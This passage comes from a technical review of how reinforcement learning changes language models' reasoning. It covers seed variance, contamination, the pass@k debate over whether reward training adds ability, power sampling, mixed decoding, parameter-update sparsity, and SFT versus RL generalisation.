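Those repeated tests all used finished models. Training also involves randomness, so repeating the same recipe produces a different network. This is an old problem in reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 study of simulated control tasks in which changing only the random seed produced learning curves that didn't overlap.

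For language models, the spread in scores seems to depend on the model, the task and the size of the test. In *SD-Search* (2026), which trained 3-billion-parameter models to answer questions with a search tool, the standard deviation over five training runs was 0.6 to 1.0 points on tests with more than 3,000 questions and 2.2 to 2.8 points on a test with 125. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) reports a spread of mostly 1 to 3 points for a 4-billion-parameter model, but 5.6 in one maths case and 6.9 in one programming case. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports at most half a point for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on programming problems.

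If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, researchers need about 35 runs of each recipe to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Most papers report three to five runs, or only one. *DyJR* (2026) used three and acknowledges that they give only a limited estimate of the variation. It also warns that scores can be too high when researchers use the test itself to choose which saved version of a model to report.

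Results also vary between supervised fine-tuning runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model, identical except for the seed, differed by more than the effect of any data or recipe change it tested.

### Old problems and fresh ones

Contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data, can inflate any of these scores. A model that has seen an answer may produce it without solving the problem, and may write plausible steps leading to it. Contamination also makes it harder to tell whether reward training has improved reasoning. If a base model has partly memorized an answer and produces it in 2% of attempts, training can raise that to 90% without improving the model's reasoning. Researchers have raised this concern about the Qwen models used in many of these experiments.

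Chen and colleagues wrote their 164 programming problems by hand because their model had trained on public code from GitHub, where more than ten repositories contained solutions to problems from a well-known competition site. But once people publish a hand-written test and discuss it online, later models may train on it.

A program can generate new problems, with answers, for every test. It can produce thousands of them, which makes scores less noisy than those from a 30-problem exam, and it can control how many steps each problem needs. Zhang and colleagues removed exact duplicates within and between their training and test sets, so no model could have seen a test problem word for word.

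Scores on generated tests can be very stable across versions. *DERELAB* (2026) tested eight models on 20 generated versions of its easy problems, which require reasoning with rules that have exceptions. About 95% of the variation in accuracy came from differences between the models and tasks, and very little came from differences between versions.

Stable scores on generated problems can still measure a narrow ability, because the problems usually come from a few templates. A model trained on the same templates may learn their patterns without getting better at other kinds of reasoning. A stronger test uses problems that need more steps than any in training or have a different structure.

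## Does reinforcement add ability or make known solutions more likely?

Base models often overtake their reward-trained versions when given enough attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues concluded from this in 2025 that a reward-trained model's reasoning comes from its base model and can't go beyond it with current methods. Later work has mostly confirmed the measurements, but they don't fully support the conclusion.

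### Where the base model overtakes

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared five base models with versions other teams had trained using GRPO or a close variant. Four were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the fifth was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The six maths tests ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME 2024. For programming and for maths problems with pictures, the starting models had already had some fine-tuning. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples. Each model got up to 128 attempts per problem on most of the larger maths tests and up to 1,024 on the AIME.

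The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Two models known for strong AIME results scored nearly 30 points above their base models on AIME 2024 with one attempt, but the base models overtook them too as attempts increased. The programming and picture tests showed the same pattern.

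A base model can catch up with its trained version after relatively few attempts per problem. In *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with its trained version on 500 MATH problems, using 24 ways of sampling. With up to four attempts, the base model did worse under all 24. With 16 attempts, it matched or beat the trained model under 13 of them.

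The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with six algorithms on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions. The table shows some of the results, in percent, on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on 500 problems from MATH.

| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
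|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Every algorithm more than doubled accuracy on a single attempt. But on Omni-MATH, every trained model's single-attempt accuracy was still more than 40 points below what the base model reached with 256 attempts, so models could still improve much by making occasional successes reliable.

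### From the curves to "bounded by the base model"

The argument that training only changes how often the base model's own solutions appear has three premises. Given enough attempts, the base model solves at least as many problems as the trained model. Those problems include nearly all the ones the trained model solves. The base model also gives a high probability to the trained model's solutions.

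The table supports a weaker version of the first step. At 256 attempts, most of the trained models are about level with the base model, and on MATH500 all six algorithms finish one to six problems ahead of it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result across five starting models, with ordinary reward training lowering pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points. In these short runs, training changed performance at large k very little in either direction.

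The clear loss in the table comes after 450 steps of GRPO. By then the model had seen each of its 2,000 training problems about 29 times. It solved 42.5% of them on the first attempt, compared with 28.3% of new problems from the same collection. Some of the lost coverage may therefore come from overfitting to a small training set. Less varied output explains another part. When the researchers raised the temperature until a trained model's output was as varied as the base model's, the trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

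In the lists that Yue and colleagues published, the starting models also solved almost every problem that the trained models solved. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

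The evidence for the third step is much thinner. It rests on perplexity, which for a response y of T tokens to a problem x is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

Perplexity is low when a model gives each token a high probability. The researchers picked two AIME problems at random, sampled 16 responses to each from the base model and 16 from the trained model, and measured the base model's perplexity on every response. Its perplexity on the trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for its own, so the trained model's responses were typical of what the base model writes.

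Two problems are a very small sample, and an average over tokens can hide one very unlikely token that a solution depends on. Suppose the base model gives one necessary token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a million. That token raises the solution's perplexity by only 1.4%, yet the base model would write the solution at most once in a million attempts. Low perplexity is good evidence that the two models write similarly, but it doesn't show that the base model would ever find the solution.

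The comparison with distillation, which means imitating a stronger model's solutions, supports the argument more. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored well above its base model at every k, while a reward-trained model from the same base did not. So pass@k at large k can detect an added ability, at least on that test. But distillation also showed the model the steps of a solution, while reward training gave it only a score of 0 or 1.

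A small number of such solutions may be enough. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what a model could solve. They fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and then ran ordinary GRPO. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models. They also chose the training problems by difficulty, so the teacher's solutions may not explain the whole gain. Still, the result fits the idea that reinforcement stalls because the model never samples a first correct solution.

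### Right answers from wrong steps

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute the first step of the argument, objecting that many of the base model's late successes are lucky. In one example, an AIME problem asks about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model assumed the rhombus was a square, put its centre in the wrong place, and still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

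CoT-Pass@K uses the standard pass@k estimator but counts an attempt as correct only if its answer is right and its steps are sound. If two of 16 attempts reach the right answer, ordinary pass@k is 0.77 at k = 8. If one of those two used faulty steps, CoT-Pass@K is 0.50.

Wen and colleagues applied both measures to Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with DAPO. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. On MATH500 and a set of easier competition problems, the base model could already solve nearly everything by sound steps, so there was little to gain. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because its training problems were all mathematical and had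 whole-number answers. There was also no clear gap at large K when reward training on maths began from a distilled 7-billion-parameter model.

These results depend on the grader, a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. It judged each solution three times, and the researchers report results for solutions that passed at least once, at least twice or all three times. But the three verdicts can share the same mistake, and at large k a few mistakes can change the result. Suppose 50 of a base model's 1,024 attempts reach the right answer by faulty steps, and the grader wrongly passes 2% of faulty solutions. The chance that at least one of the 50 passes, so that the problem counts as solved, is 64%. Mistakes of this kind favour the base model, so they can't explain the gap.

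Wrongly rejecting sound solutions has the opposite effect. If a base model finds one sound solution in 1,024 attempts and the grader rejects it, the base model gets no credit for the problem, while a trained model with hundreds of sound solutions still does. However, Wen and colleagues read cases where the base model had right answers but no accepted solution, and they agreed with the grader's objections. Yue and colleagues, who also checked solutions by hand, found fewer lucky successes. Of the hardest GSM8K problems that their base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one sound solution, as did most on the AIME. They used a smaller model and had removed AIME problems that looked easy to guess, so both findings could be right. Guessing probably explains part of the base model's catch-up on the AIME and much less of it on easier tests.

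Programming should be a cleaner test, because a program seldom passes a full set of tests by luck. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B, a reward-trained model, stayed ahead of the distilled model it started from on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, at up to 1,024 attempts. But *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found the same two models nearly tied on version 6 of the benchmark with more attempts, where the starting model solved 64.1% of problems and the trained one 63.4%. The two studies may differ in their sampling settings, and until someone explains the discrepancy, the programming results should be treated as weak evidence for either view.

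Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO makes sound reasoning more common, on average, whenever sound steps are more likely than faulty ones to end in the right answer. Their setup is essentially the two-strategy model of careful work and guessing. The theorem is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view because it explains how training strengthens sound reasoning the model already samples, but not how the model finds a method it never samples.

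### Longer training, and problems gained and lost

Another reply is that most experiments stop too soon. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on more kinds of task. According to Sun and colleagues' summary, the prolonged training let the model solve tasks that the starting model failed even with many attempts. ProRL uses GRPO with a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference copy of the model, but periodically replaces that copy with a newer one, so the model can move far from its starting point in stages.

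Wu and colleagues, four of whom also wrote ProRL, tested the resulting model with far more attempts. The starting model, R1-Distill 1.5B, was a distilled model rather than a raw base model. The table shows pass@k in percent on some puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated problems.

| Puzzle | Start, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Largest k | Start, largest k | ProRL, largest k |
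|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a 20-point graph | 0 | 88 | 4,096 | 90 | 100 |
| Dice | 0 | 18 | 8,192 | 100 | 100 |
| Boxnet | 2 | 10 | 16,384 | 35 | 49 |
| Family relationships | 14 | 84 | 1,024 | 100 | 88 |
| Counting legs | 4 | 28 | 1,024 | 40 | 30 |

In graph colouring, the model must colour each point so that no two connected points match. ProRL's success rate rose from almost zero to nearly 100%, and its starting model was still slightly behind after 4,096 attempts. On Boxnet, the gap was still wide after 16,384 attempts. On the last two puzzles, the starting model ended up ahead.

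Part of the apparent gain on such puzzles comes from answer format. ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym problems, while the starting model often gave answers the checker couldn't read, such as a fraction in the wrong notation. Wu and colleagues rewrote the instructions and made the checker less strict, so their comparison is fairer to the starting model than ProRL's original scores.

They also compared the models problem by problem, because the total can stay the same while the set of solved problems changes. A problem counts as gained if only the trained model solved it at least once, and as lost if only the starting model did. The 1.5- to 14-billion-parameter models got between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts per problem, depending on the test, and OLMo 2 got 256.

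| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, second version | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Chance alone would move some rarely solved problems in and out of the count, but gains and losses would then be about equal. A split of 48 gains to 175 losses is far too uneven to be chance. The Phi model's split of 16 to 23 could be, since 39 coin tosses come out at least that uneven about a third of the time. Of the 163 problems that the first version of ProRL lost, 26 came from SimpleQA, which tests factual recall rather than reasoning.

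Facts are a useful comparison because a model can't work out most of them by reasoning through more steps. *Beyond Reasoning*, a 2026 study of reward training for factual recall, found that trained models had a large advantage at up to 64 attempts, which narrowed as the number approached 256. The study concludes that training mainly makes facts the model already holds easier to retrieve. That explanation is convincing for facts but less certain for puzzles, where a model can combine steps it already knows into a solution it has never written.

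Longer training doesn't help by itself. When Wu and colleagues followed an ordinary DAPO run for 300 steps, pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On AIME 2025 it rose from 70.0% to 73.3%, then fell to 66.7%. If ProRL expanded what its model can solve, the wider range of tasks and the changes to the algorithm probably contributed, along with the extra steps.

### Solutions with a probability of one in a billion

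A softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so a language model that samples without restrictions could write any text. In that sense, every base model contains every solution, as does even a network with random parameters. The claim that a solution was "already in the base model" is therefore informative about reasoning only with a threshold for how likely the model must be to produce it.

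Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a billion attempts. The solution would have about a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a test with 1,024 attempts, and an even chance would require nearly 700 million. In reward training with eight rollouts per group, it would appear only about once in 125 million groups. If a trained model then solved the problem half the time, no user would say that training had just made a known solution more likely, although mathematically that is what happened.

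Whether reinforcement appears to add ability depends on how many attempts the models get. In the graph-colouring puzzle, the starting model solved 2% of problems within eight attempts and ProRL solved all of them, which looks like a new ability. But the starting model solved 90% within 4,096 attempts, which looks like reinforcement made known solutions more likely. Even thousands of failed attempts don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures, the true success rate per attempt could still be as high as one in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

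The sampling settings can also rule solutions out completely. In Yue and colleagues' main experiments and Wu and colleagues' comparisons, the models drew each token only from the most likely tokens, which together made up 95% of the probability. A solution that needs a token outside that set can't appear, however many attempts the model gets. The tests may therefore understate what a base model could write, though lucky guesses may also lead them to overstate it.

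A calculation by Wu and colleagues suggests that the objective itself does not hold a model near its starting point. If training reached the exact optimum of the penalised objective, it would multiply the probability of every correct solution to a problem by the same factor, so pass@k could never fall. With a reward of 1 and a penalty weight β of 0.04, the odds of a correct answer would grow by a factor of e²⁵, or about 72 billion, which would raise a success rate of one in a billion to about 99%.

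Real training falls short of this optimum because it learns from a limited number of samples and because every update to the shared parameters also affects other problems. These limits help explain why models seldom gain solutions they never sampled and why they lose some they had. The bound found by Yue and colleagues therefore depends on how well a training method explores, and a better method could move it. They suggest better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment as ways to go further.

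### What small models can tell us about the strongest systems

Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, as Wen and colleagues point out. Many of the training runs used a few thousand to 17,000 maths problems and lasted a few hundred steps. At any model size, a group in which every rollout fails gives GRPO no learning signal. But a stronger base model fails completely on fewer problems, and a developer with more computing power can run more rollouts on a wider range of tasks. Experiments on small models are therefore useful for understanding how the algorithm works, but are a poor guide to how much it can achieve.

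The strongest systems may also alternate fine-tuning and reinforcement over several rounds, as DeepSeek-R1 did. Wen and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on solutions from its DAPO-trained version nearly reproduced that version's performance. If each round starts from a model that already solves harder problems, a limit measured against one round's starting model is weak evidence of what the model can solve after all the rounds.

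By late 2026, AI systems had solved famous open problems. No earlier text contained the solutions, so the systems can't simply have recalled them.

Such results don't settle the dispute, because making familiar steps more reliable can be enough to produce something new. Suppose a proof needs 200 steps and a base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It would complete the proof less than once in a billion attempts. If training raised the reliability of each step to 99.9%, the model would complete the proof 82% of the time.

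The finished systems' results also depend on pretraining, search and tools, and developers don't always disclose enough to separate these contributions, as in OpenAI's announcement of o1. To measure what reinforcement added, researchers would have to give the version of the system from before reward training the same problem, tools and number of attempts.

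## What does reinforcement change that imitation does not?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually trains a model on solutions that somebody else wrote, while reward training uses the model's own attempts. Both can greatly improve a model's mathematics, so test scores alone don't show what the training changed. To find out, researchers have altered one feature of a base model's writing at a time, and compared models' internal activity, parameters and performance on unrelated tasks.

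### Sharpening a base model without training it

If reward training only makes a base model's most likely solutions even more likely, sampling differently from the base model should have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* with a method called power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete response to a power α and rescales the results to sum to one. They set α to 4, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

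Lowering the temperature also sharpens a model's output, but it does so one token at a time, so it can favour different solutions from power sampling. In an example adapted from theirs, a base model starts a solution with "Factor" 40% of the time and then always continues the same way. It starts with "Expand" 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among three continuations, so each of these solutions has a probability of 20%. With α = 2, power sampling squares the probabilities of whole solutions, giving 0.16 for "Factor" and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for "Expand", so it starts with "Factor" 57% of the time. Lowering the temperature squares the probabilities of the first words instead, giving 0.16 and 0.36, so "Factor" drops to 31%.

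Rescaling the probabilities exactly would mean summing over every possible text. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios. The program picks a random position in a draft, keeps the text before it and has the model rewrite the rest. It accepts the new version with probability

min{ 1, [p(new)^α · q(old)] / [p(old)^α · q(new)] }

where p is the base model's probability for the whole response and q is the probability of writing that version's ending from the shared beginning. Drafting and rewriting take about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. At no point does the program check an answer.

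On MATH500, power sampling raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after GRPO training on similar problems. On a set of short programming problems, power sampling reached 57.3% and GRPO 53.7%. If these results held generally, most of what reward training adds to single-attempt accuracy would already be present in the base model's probabilities, and the training would do little more than sharpen them.

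The same results also give reasons for doubt. Lowering the temperature alone raised the MATH500 score to 69.0%, achieving two-thirds of GRPO's gain, so power sampling added only the last 5.8 points. Some of the GRPO runs were also weak baselines. GRPO barely improved the small Phi-3.5 model on MATH500 and lowered its programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so power sampling's large advantage there probably reflects a poor training run.

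### Borrowing one token in 25

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested several explanations on the same pair of models. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on maths problems, without prior fine-tuning, and gave both versions the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then altered how the base model wrote its responses and measured how much of the gain this reproduced.

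Power sampling did not consistently recover any of it. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling, but always choosing the most likely token scored 13.3%. On the 2024 problems it scored 9.6%, below both other methods. The share of responses that ended in repetition also rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, perhaps because models assign high probability to repetitive text.

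On MATH500, power sampling raised accuracy only from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reward training reached 84.4%. This conflicts with Karan and Du's results less than it seems to, because the ordinary sampling here already used a temperature of 0.6 and so included some sharpening. The two studies still differ in how close power sampling came to GRPO, but they used different base models and training runs. A better sampler might also improve accuracy further. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) reports better results from rewriting at places where the next token is uncertain instead of at random ones, though it isn't clear that this would close a gap of 11 points.

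Next, Zhang and colleagues combined the base and trained models in one decoder. At each position, the program runs both models on the same text so far and compares their most likely next tokens. It samples from the base model as usual when these match, and uses the trained model's most likely token when they differ. They differed at about 4% of positions, and all other tokens came from the base model. The table compares this mixed decoder with simpler changes.

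| How the response is written | pass@1 | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, with a rule that inserts "Wait" | 4.5% | below 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| Mixed decoder | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The mixed decoder may have recovered the whole gain, since the 95% interval for the share it recovered runs from 77% to 109%. On MATH500, it recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including one from the Llama family.

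Changing 4% of the tokens can have a large effect on a response. The mixed decoder's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, about 250 of them borrowed, and the base model continued from text that included each borrowed token. In one response, after a calculation that came to 809, the borrowed word was "Wait", and the text went on to check for double-counting. A single word at that point can determine whether an error reaches the final answer. The borrowed tokens also nearly doubled the length of the base model's responses, which had averaged 3,248 tokens.

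The first token borrowed from the trained model was always "Alright", which is how that model usually begins. Forcing the base model to start with that word, with no other borrowed tokens, recovered 35% of the gain. The base model often starts calculating at once, and "Alright" may steer it towards a kind of careful solution that begins this way in its training data. The later borrowed tokens mattered more, adding 5.2 points. Much of that came from the trained model's particular choices, since using the base model's own top choice at the same positions added only 1.5 points.

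No simple rule about reflective words reproduced this benefit. The trained model writes "Wait" 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model, so Zhang and colleagues made the base model write it whenever a new section heading followed a formula. Accuracy fell by more than half. They also looked at problems that the base model failed in all 16 attempts but the mixed decoder sometimes solved. In the successful responses, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and less than 3% were pause words and similar markers. Phrases like "Wait" seem to account for little of the benefit unless they come at the right moment.

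The mixed decoder also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Using one of the two models for each whole response, in proportions that gave the same pass@1, solved only 61.5%. The mixed decoder's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. In the dispute over pass@k, this result makes a trained model's poor score at large k weaker evidence about the value of what it learned. The training taught useful choices and also narrowed the output, and the two effects can be at least partly separated. The result doesn't show that reward training created solutions the base model could never write.

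### The choices that training adjusts

Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's confidence is a good predictor of where training changes its next-token probabilities most. A standard measure of confidence is entropy, −Σ p log p, summed over the possible next tokens. It is zero when the model is certain and about 0.69 when it is split evenly between two tokens.

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote when answering AIME problems. Over half had an entropy below 0.01, while the most uncertain fifth were above 0.67. The uncertain tokens were often words that set the direction of an argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "thus". The near-certain ones were mostly word endings and pieces of formulas. Reward training mostly preserved this pattern. In responses from a 14-billion-parameter model after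 training, 87% of the positions in its most uncertain fifth were also in the base model's.

Wang and colleagues then ran DAPO using updates from only the most uncertain 20% of tokens. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 63.5% on AIME 2024 and 56.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 55.8% and 45.6% when trained on all tokens. The gains were about 5 points at 14 billion parameters, and there was almost no difference at 8 billion. Training on only the other 80% of tokens worked much worse.

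In a softmax, the slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p, so a token with a probability of 0.999 gets a gradient 500 times smaller than one with a probability of 0.5. Leaving out the near-certain tokens therefore removes little of the update, which explains why the restricted training did no harm but not why the larger models improved. Wang and colleagues suggest that the restriction preserved more exploration. Their evidence comes mainly from Qwen models. They also tried Llama 3.1 8B, which needed fine-tuning before reward training could start, but they consider those results less convincing because its scores stayed low.

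### Learning when to use a skill

The mixed decoder borrows finished tokens, so it can't show whether the base model has the skills behind them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked for those skills inside the network. They used a reasoning model's internal activity to sort the sentences in its solutions into 5 to 15 groups, which correspond roughly to operations such as checking a result or returning to an earlier step. For each group, they found a vector (a list of numbers) that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its internal activity.

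In the combined system, the base model writes the text. Where the reasoning model would choose a different next token, its internal activity determines which vector to add. The reasoning model thus determines when a step happens, but the base model has to carry it out.

This method recovered an average of 76% of the improvement over the base model on three maths tests for four models trained by reinforcement alone, compared with 11% for five models whose training included imitating worked solutions. The cleanest comparison is between two models trained from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base. On GSM8K, the method recovered 94% of the improvement for the model trained with rewards and 32% for the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Adding a vector for a randomly chosen group recovered only 20% to 28% of the improvement in the two pairs of base and reward-trained models that the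 researchers tested, so the timing and choice of step mattered.

This supports the idea that reward training mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while imitation can also teach it new steps. The support is weaker on harder problems. For the two largest reward-trained models, the system recovered only about half of the gain on the two tests of competition maths. A dozen kinds of step may be too few to describe what those models learned, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that the low figure for imitation could come from limits in how they found the vectors, in which case the base model might already contain the steps.

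### How many parameters change?

Reward training also seems to leave most of a network's parameters unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reward training, including some trained on preference pairs. Between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters were unchanged, within a small tolerance. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the figure was 86%, even after more than 8,000 training steps. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% were unchanged.

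The changed parameters were spread across almost every part of the network. When the researchers repeated one training run and let only those parameters change, the resulting model scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.8% for the original run. They had to finish the first run to know which parameters to train, so this doesn't by itself reduce the computation needed for training.

Two 2026 studies showed that much of this apparent lack of change comes from rounding. Models usually run with parameters in bfloat16, a compact format that can't represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of a parameter's value. A parameter of 0.5, for example, has to move by roughly 0.002 before its stored value changes. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), reinforcement needs small step sizes to remain stable, and these keep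 most changes below that threshold. Training software also keeps a more precise copy of the parameters, where small changes can add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that in a GRPO run, only 0.54% of the parameters in the precise copy stayed the same.

So reward training adjusts nearly every parameter, but mostly by amounts too small to affect the bfloat16 version of the model that runs. SFT changes more of the parameters in that version. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) repeated the count with a method designed for bfloat16 and found 36% to 92% of parameters unchanged after reward training, compared with typically 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. However, smaller training steps could produce much of that difference regardless of the reward.

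The number of parameters that change in training seems to depend more on the source of the training text than on the reward. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model to imitate correct solutions it had written itself, and 91% of its parameters stayed the same. Training on preference pairs written by other models left only about 7% unchanged. A model is already close to producing the text it wrote itself, so learning from that text requires less change.

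The parameters that reinforcement changes also vary between runs, so they shouldn't be thought of as a fixed reasoning circuit that every run finds. In two runs that differed only in the random seed, about 60% of the changed parameters were the same, compared with 37% expected by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that different reward-trained models don't converge on shared directions of change, whereas fine-tuned models do. Two runs can therefore change many of the same parameters in different directions.

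### What carries over, and what is lost

A model that has learned a method should be able to use it when the details of a task change. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* with a card game and a navigation task. In the game, the model must combine the values of four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt stated the new rule each time.

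The researchers fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on each task, then continued training it with either more SFT or reinforcement, using the same amount of compute for each. The table shows the share of games won and the share of correct navigation steps under the changed rules.

| Task under the new rule | Starting point | After reinforcement | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
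| Cards, shown as pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, with street images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

After SFT, the model did so badly on navigation that it had presumably kept giving compass directions. Reinforcement improved every score, though by only 3 to 4 points in the card game. It also let the model try again after feedback on a wrong answer, an advantage that has little to do with the reward. Performance in the card game under the new rule rose by 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only half a point with one.

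The paper's title also oversimplifies, since the gains from reinforcement in these experiments depended on a moderate amount of imitation first. When the researchers applied reinforcement directly to the Llama base model, every run failed because the model's rambling responses contained nothing the checker could score. Reinforcement also couldn't restore performance under the new rule after too much SFT.

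In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether training a model only on mathematics helps or harms it on other tasks. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same problems. One copy imitated a larger Qwen model's solutions that had correct final answers, and the other was trained using GRPO with a reward for the right answer. Average maths accuracy rose from 27.7% to 49.8% with imitation and to 53.8% with reinforcement.

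Both copies also got better at other kinds of reasoning, such as science questions and planning. Averaged over four tests, the base model scored 30.2%, the imitating copy 45.3% and the reinforced copy 51.0%. The two copies differed much more on tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a conversation or following formatting instructions. On those tasks, the average score fell from 45.7% to 21.1% after imitation but rose to 53.2% after reinforcement.

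One example suggests how the damage happens. When asked to write a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets, the imitating copy departed from the base model's preferences at 158 tokens, compared with 14 for the reinforced copy. Many of the 158 were words like "Hmm" and "Wait", because the copy was deliberating over a simple request as if it were a maths problem. Some of the lost points may reflect the form of the responses rather than a loss of knowledge. A fall from 35.7% to 2.3% on a test about made-up facts could mean that the grader often couldn't find an answer in the response. Users would still notice this problem.

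The idea that reinforcement causes less forgetting than imitation has since become common. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues for it in the case of online reinforcement, where the model learns from responses it is currently producing. This should protect other abilities because rewards can only strengthen text that the model already writes, while imitation pushes it towards every habit in the examples, including those unrelated to getting the answer right.

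But this explanation concerns whose text the model learns from, and most of these comparisons change both that and the training method. In Huan and colleagues' comparison, the copy trained by imitation learned from another model's solutions, while the reinforced copy learned from its own. A fairer test would add a third copy, fine-tuned on its own correct solutions, as in STaR. Mukherjee and colleagues' parameter counts suggest that this third copy would behave more like the reinforced one.

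*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement generalises better in models that handle images and text, but it also treats the gap as partly a matter of data and tries to close it by filtering the examples used for SFT. It notes that small models can reason better after imitating a stronger model than after reinforcement. A small model that rarely solves a problem by itself may gain more from a stronger model's solutions than it loses by forgetting.

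## When does reinforcement build new multi-step skills?

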